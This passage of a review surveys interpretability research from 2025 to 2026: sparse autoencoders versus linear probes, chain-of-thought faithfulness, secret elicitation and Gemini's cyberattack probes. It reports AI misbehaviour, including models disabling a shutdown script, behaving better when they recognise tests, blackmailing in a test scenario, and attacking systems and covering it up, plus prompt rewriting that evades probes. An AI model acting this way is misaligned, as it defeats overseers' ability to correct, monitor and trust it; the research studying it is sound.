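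The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on five to about 20 latents were nearly perfect in distribution but clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One possible reason the Gemma Scope SAEs did worse than the linear probe was that they had been trained on ordinary text, without the model's own replies in conversation. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

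The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations to test whether the SAEs were losing information. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test data, presumably in AUROC, but 0.048 lower out of distribution, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. The part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct therefore contained information useful for recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

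Because the probe scored 0.999, this task could not have shown a clear advantage for SAEs. They could still have matched the probe, and Nanda wrote afterwards that he would have been happy with a close second. The team could not determine why the SAEs fell short. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly or missed them. The SAEs may also have represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones.

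The SAEs did help the team clean up their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before running the comparison. The corrections probably helped the linear probe too, since the probe could have learned the same false clue, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

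Smith and colleagues also criticized a common way of scoring SAEs. Researchers have a language model describe each latent, test how well the description predicts the latent's activations, and average the scores over all latents. An SAE could score well even if thousands of its readable latents almost never activated while a few unreadable ones activated very often. The team recommended weighting each latent by how often it activates. They also added a penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency, which removed most of the very frequent latents from JumpReLU SAEs but made the SAEs slightly less accurate. They weren't sure this was progress, because the penalty might only have split each unreadable latent into several rarer ones.

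The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, at least for a while. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, though they did not call them useless, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The harmful-intent result would not have been enough on its own, but other groups had reported similar failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks.

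SAE research continued anyway. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which has over a trillion trained parameters. It covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new SAE variant from June 2026.

### A broader comparison

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was the most thorough of the parallel studies. It used the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and covered 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising logical entailment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two were not fully independent, but Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another group.

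They asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data, once with SAE probes available and once without. Selecting on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

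The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or mislabelled up to half the examples. SAE probes brought no improvement on average in any of these conditions. SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data.

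One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with the language changed for the test. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the probe's eight latents by relevance, putting one for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the score by 0.024. For this task at least, the SAE probe had learned accidental patterns that someone reading the latents' descriptions could remove.

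Kantamneni and colleagues also found SAEs useful for checking datasets, but simpler methods could do the same. For example, they could find accidental patterns by looking at the texts that scored highest on an ordinary linear probe. This weakens the one positive result of the harmful-intent study, although Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

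### What the critics disputed

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in the comments that the harmful-intent experiment did not really test SAEs. He said even a perfect SAE might not help, because nothing guarantees that a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few understandable concepts. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use. He also thought the team had drawn too narrow a conclusion. If a simple classifier beats an interpretability method, he wrote, people should become less confident in interpretability as a whole, not only in SAEs.

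Conmy agreed with most of this. He replied to Marks that he had "more broadly updated down on interp" and had done little mechanistic interpretability since the project's first experiments. He had moved to evaluations and to other work on models' internals. He still thought SAEs were achieving less than the field's investment in them warranted. Nanda stressed that his own change of mind was based on many results, and said the team disagreed about how much weight to give this one.

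Another commenter objected that the task began with a human concept. A model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the human one, and an SAE could capture the model's concept faithfully but score badly against human labels. Predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, would better test whether the SAE had captured that concept. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make SAEs better detectors, since the people who monitor a model need to find what they themselves consider harmful.

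### The return to neurons

The case for SAEs had also assumed that plain neurons were too tangled to interpret. By 2026 several groups disputed this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. Co-author Jacob Steinhardt had also worked on the indirect-object circuit.

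In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. He had helped produce some of that evidence in work on the image model InceptionV1, and he now attributes it to flaws in that model's architecture. When he added later design improvements without changing the model's size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts instead of unrelated ones. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function.

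His colleagues gave more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

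Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers examine a neuron. Earlier studies mostly looked at the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

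The Goodfire sparsity result came from a single model. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), soon tested it on 23 models and reported in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number grows about twentyfold. An explanation of one prediction could therefore become very long, even if each neuron is readable.

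Neurons have a practical advantage over SAEs because they come with the model and need no extra training. But they have much the same weakness on the kind of task that SAEs failed in 2025. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

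## Reasoning models, probes and the case for practical interpretability, 2025 to 2026

While the case for SAEs was weakening, developers began to train reasoning models, also called thinking models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most interpretability methods, including ACDC, explain how a model gets from one input to the next token. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, picks each one partly at random and reads it back as input, so a circuit for any single token explains little of the answer. But the chain of thought is in ordinary language, so anyone can read it. Much of the research that Conmy supervised in 2025 was about how far to trust it and which parts of it matter.

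### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Earlier studies had planted a hint in the prompt and found that models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similarly unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then separately asked the same question with the two things swapped, so that one answer had to be yes and the other no. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. With the places swapped, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those wrong answers, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

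A model that is merely unsure will also contradict itself sometimes. The team therefore counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model got one version right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, over ten attempts at each.
- Across all questions of that type, its answers leaned at least 5% towards yes or towards no.
- On the version it got wrong more often, the right answer went against that lean.

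Among 15 models tested on 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, a thinking model, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a longer budget because it made up reasons for answering questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

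The high rates are more trustworthy than the low ones. In earlier versions of the paper, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and fell when the team removed more of the ambiguous questions. The team estimates that about 2% of the final dataset is still ambiguous. This remaining ambiguity could easily explain Claude's two pairs, but not the roughly 650 from GPT-4o-mini.

The cause is less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean towards an answer first and then write reasoning to support it. Alternatively, the new wording might make a model recall different facts and then reason faithfully from them. In the eight models with the most unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs differed only in the facts, such as two release dates for the same film. A median of 18% used the same facts but different arguments, which differences in recall cannot explain. Probes could also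 partly detect the lean before the model had written any reasoning.

Conmy led the paper's second study, on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The team took solutions with the right final answer and searched them for plainly illogical steps that the model never acknowledged. One problem was to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, was correct. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step invalid. For all three developers tested, thinking models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models.

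The team concluded that a chain of thought is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that the answer is sound. They also stressed that most of the reasoning they examined was faithful.

### Which sentences matter

Faithful reasoning can still be too long to check closely. The 20 solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied for *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences. One way to find the important sentences is to interrupt the model after each one, make it answer immediately, and measure how much its answers change. Calculations matter most by this measure, but a calculation may only carry out a plan that the model chose much earlier. The test misses the plan's importance because the model can't yet answer when it has only a plan.

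The researchers therefore let the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence S, they ran it 100 times from just after S and 100 times from just before, where it wrote a new sentence T instead. They dropped the runs in which T meant much the same as S, and compared the final answers:

importance of S = KL divergence of (answers after T) from (answers after S)

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the right answer is 19. Suppose that the model answers 19 in 90% of runs after a sentence that questions the first digit, and in 50% of runs after other sentences, and that it otherwise answers 20. The importance of that sentence is

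0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

With this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt mattered more than calculations.

Two methods that examine the model's internals gave some support. The researchers found "receiver" heads, attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones expressing planning, doubt or checking. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. Results from both methods correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.22 and 0.20 on average. The results agree more on which kinds of sentence matter than on which particular sentences do. The main results come from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems.

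### What training for reasoning adds

Training might teach a model how to produce sentences of doubt, or only when to produce them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a MATS project in which Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin investigated this. They compared a reasoning model's predictions, token by token, with those of its base model. The few large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at going back over its work.

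*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* describes a hybrid built to test whether the base model lacked only the timing of backtracking. The base model wrote the text, the reasoning model decided when the base model should backtrack, and a steering vector made it do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The paper's title states the conclusion a little too neatly, since knowing when to backtrack is hard in itself. A model gets stuck if it backtracks too rarely and goes in circles if it does so too often.

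### Secrets as a test for auditors

A model may also contain information that never appears in its output. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hide a piece of knowledge and then compared ways of extracting it. Because they chose the secret, they could check whether a method had found it.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the best methods were prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues it. These attacks require no access to activations.

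Sam Marks and other researchers had run a related test. They trained a hidden goal into a model and had colleagues who didn't know the goal try to discover it. Those colleagues had a dataset that included some of the documents used in that training, so part of the task was to search for suspicious text. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents.

### Probes in Gemini

The linear probes that outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful intent were a research baseline. Less than a year later, Conmy and his colleagues had helped put probes into the public version of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. János Kramár, the first author, and Conmy, the last, are credited with equal contributions. Monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar ability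 could double the cost of running Gemini. A probe adds very little to that cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes.

The main difficulty was detecting attacks in long prompts. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that a positive average signals an attack, that ten tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, and that every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is (100 − 40)/50 = 1.2, and the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 9,990)/10,000 ≈ −0.99, and the probe misses it. Training on long prompts would help, but it was more than ten times as expensive.

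The team's alternative, called MultiMax, takes the highest score instead of the average:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small MLP has processed it, and each v_h is a direction the probe learns. In the example, the highest score is 10 however long the prompt is. The probe the team finally selected averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token has less influence.

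The team also combined probes with a language model. The system accepts prompts with clearly low probe scores, flags those with clearly high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The team weighted false alarms most heavily because requests for help with an attack look much like ordinary questions about defending a system.

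The probes did little to stop adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets past the defence, and they did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks or of harmful requests spread over several turns. They also use Gemini's internals without providing much understanding of them, and do not explain how the model represents an attack.

### The argument of December 2025

A public argument developed over whether interpretability researchers should be satisfied with that kind of result. In January 2025, Conmy had co-written, with many others, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review arguing that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements before many of the hoped-for benefits could arrive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, made a different case, calling for more work on safety problems that researchers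 could make progress on now. Nanda was the first of its eight authors and Conmy the third. A companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, discussed which problems to choose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

In its work on SAEs, the team had learned more from practical tasks than from improving reconstructions. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a goal that matters for the safety of future models, which they call a North Star, and then finding a proxy task for it that can be measured on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. They should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes, and develop new ones only when those fail.

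Their main example came from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests showed the rate of misbehaviour falling to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the measured rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The North Star is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress test awareness in a current model.

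The 8% may overstate the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaving. Subtracting it would then have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubted this but listed it as something researchers have to check.

In a second example, from the team's own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a series of mathematics problems. The team read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Conmy's earlier work had shown that a chain of thought can mislead, but here the team used it only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally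 resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

The post also shows how far Conmy's views had moved since his early work. He and his co-authors hold projects on tiny models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because the findings may not carry over to modern models. They cite self-repair, which had complicated the indirect-object study, as one reason a complete account of a network still seems far off. They argue that an additional researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem, but they do not ask everyone to stop pursuing a complete account. They acknowledge that their own team disagrees about how much basic science to do.

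### The objections

Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, objected in the comments that this way of choosing projects discourages important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. He feared that the field was settling for small improvements and evidence to persuade politicians, though he thought practical interpretability was more principled than much of the other work he had in mind. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

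The post itself partly concedes Ngo's point. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, but predicts that too many researchers will choose it because they enjoy it. It suggests about two weeks of free exploration before looking for a practical test. Neither side had figures on how researchers divide their time, so both relied on impressions to judge whether there was too much curiosity-driven work or too little.

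Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind post. He defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work, and emphasised how much that would help people debug them. One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model. The commenter added that answering even one question confidently requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer, which self-repair and negative heads make hard in practice. Conmy had helped to document both in GPT-2 Small. The commenter still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious approach, since it might transfer better to very different AI systems.

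A more practical danger is that researchers will get good at the proxy task and lose sight of the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions but miss any model that lied more carefully. They recommend continually looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and changing the task when they find one.

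By Lindsey's account, which the post summarises, his team began the Sonnet 4.5 work out of curiosity rather than with a proxy task. They steered the model towards believing that it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often in a test scenario. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without increasing the blackmail, so a team that had optimised for fewer mentions could have stopped too early. The post's best example therefore supports using a practical test at the end of a project more than choosing one at the start. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that Lindsey's team had worked differently, and thought it could explore more freely because of its good judgement and early access to new models.

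### Conmy's own statements, and Anthropic's shift

Conmy has published much less about his views as a sole author. The December post credits him with its definition of mechanistic interpretability, which separates working with a model's internals from trying to understand the model. His co-authors used this distinction to argue that the team should take on work that does either, though it had previously wanted work that did both. For example, the Gemini probes use the model's internals but involve little attempt to understand it, while reading a chain of thought is an attempt to understand a model that makes little use of its internals.

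In March 2026 he gave a lecture at Cambridge, announced as *Mechanistic Interpretability - Progress and Limits*. According to his abstract, it began with early work on vision models, moved on to circuits, SAEs and uses in deployed systems, and ended by discussing when the field's methods are the right tool and when others may suit more capable AI better. On his MATS page, he lists interpretability of reasoning models as a promising area, along with finding strange behaviour in models that nobody deliberately trained to show it.

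When Conmy joined Anthropic in June 2026, he wrote that current models were not aligned well enough for people to hand AGI development over to them, and that he preferred fixing the root causes of bad behaviour to patching it. By that standard, a probe that catches harmful requests is a patch, because it doesn't change the model. His move into training follows more directly from this preference than from anything in the December post, which is mostly about how to study existing models.

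Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise.

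Lindsey's reasons differ from those DeepMind's team gave. Nanda and colleagues had been disappointed by progress on the ambitious goal, and had found simple methods such as reading the chain of thought surprisingly effective. Lindsey emphasises that interpretability is increasingly needed, partly because he expects those simple methods to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up what they had done, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. It still makes sense to try the simplest method first in such cases, but the simplest method that works may more often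 be one that uses the model's internals.
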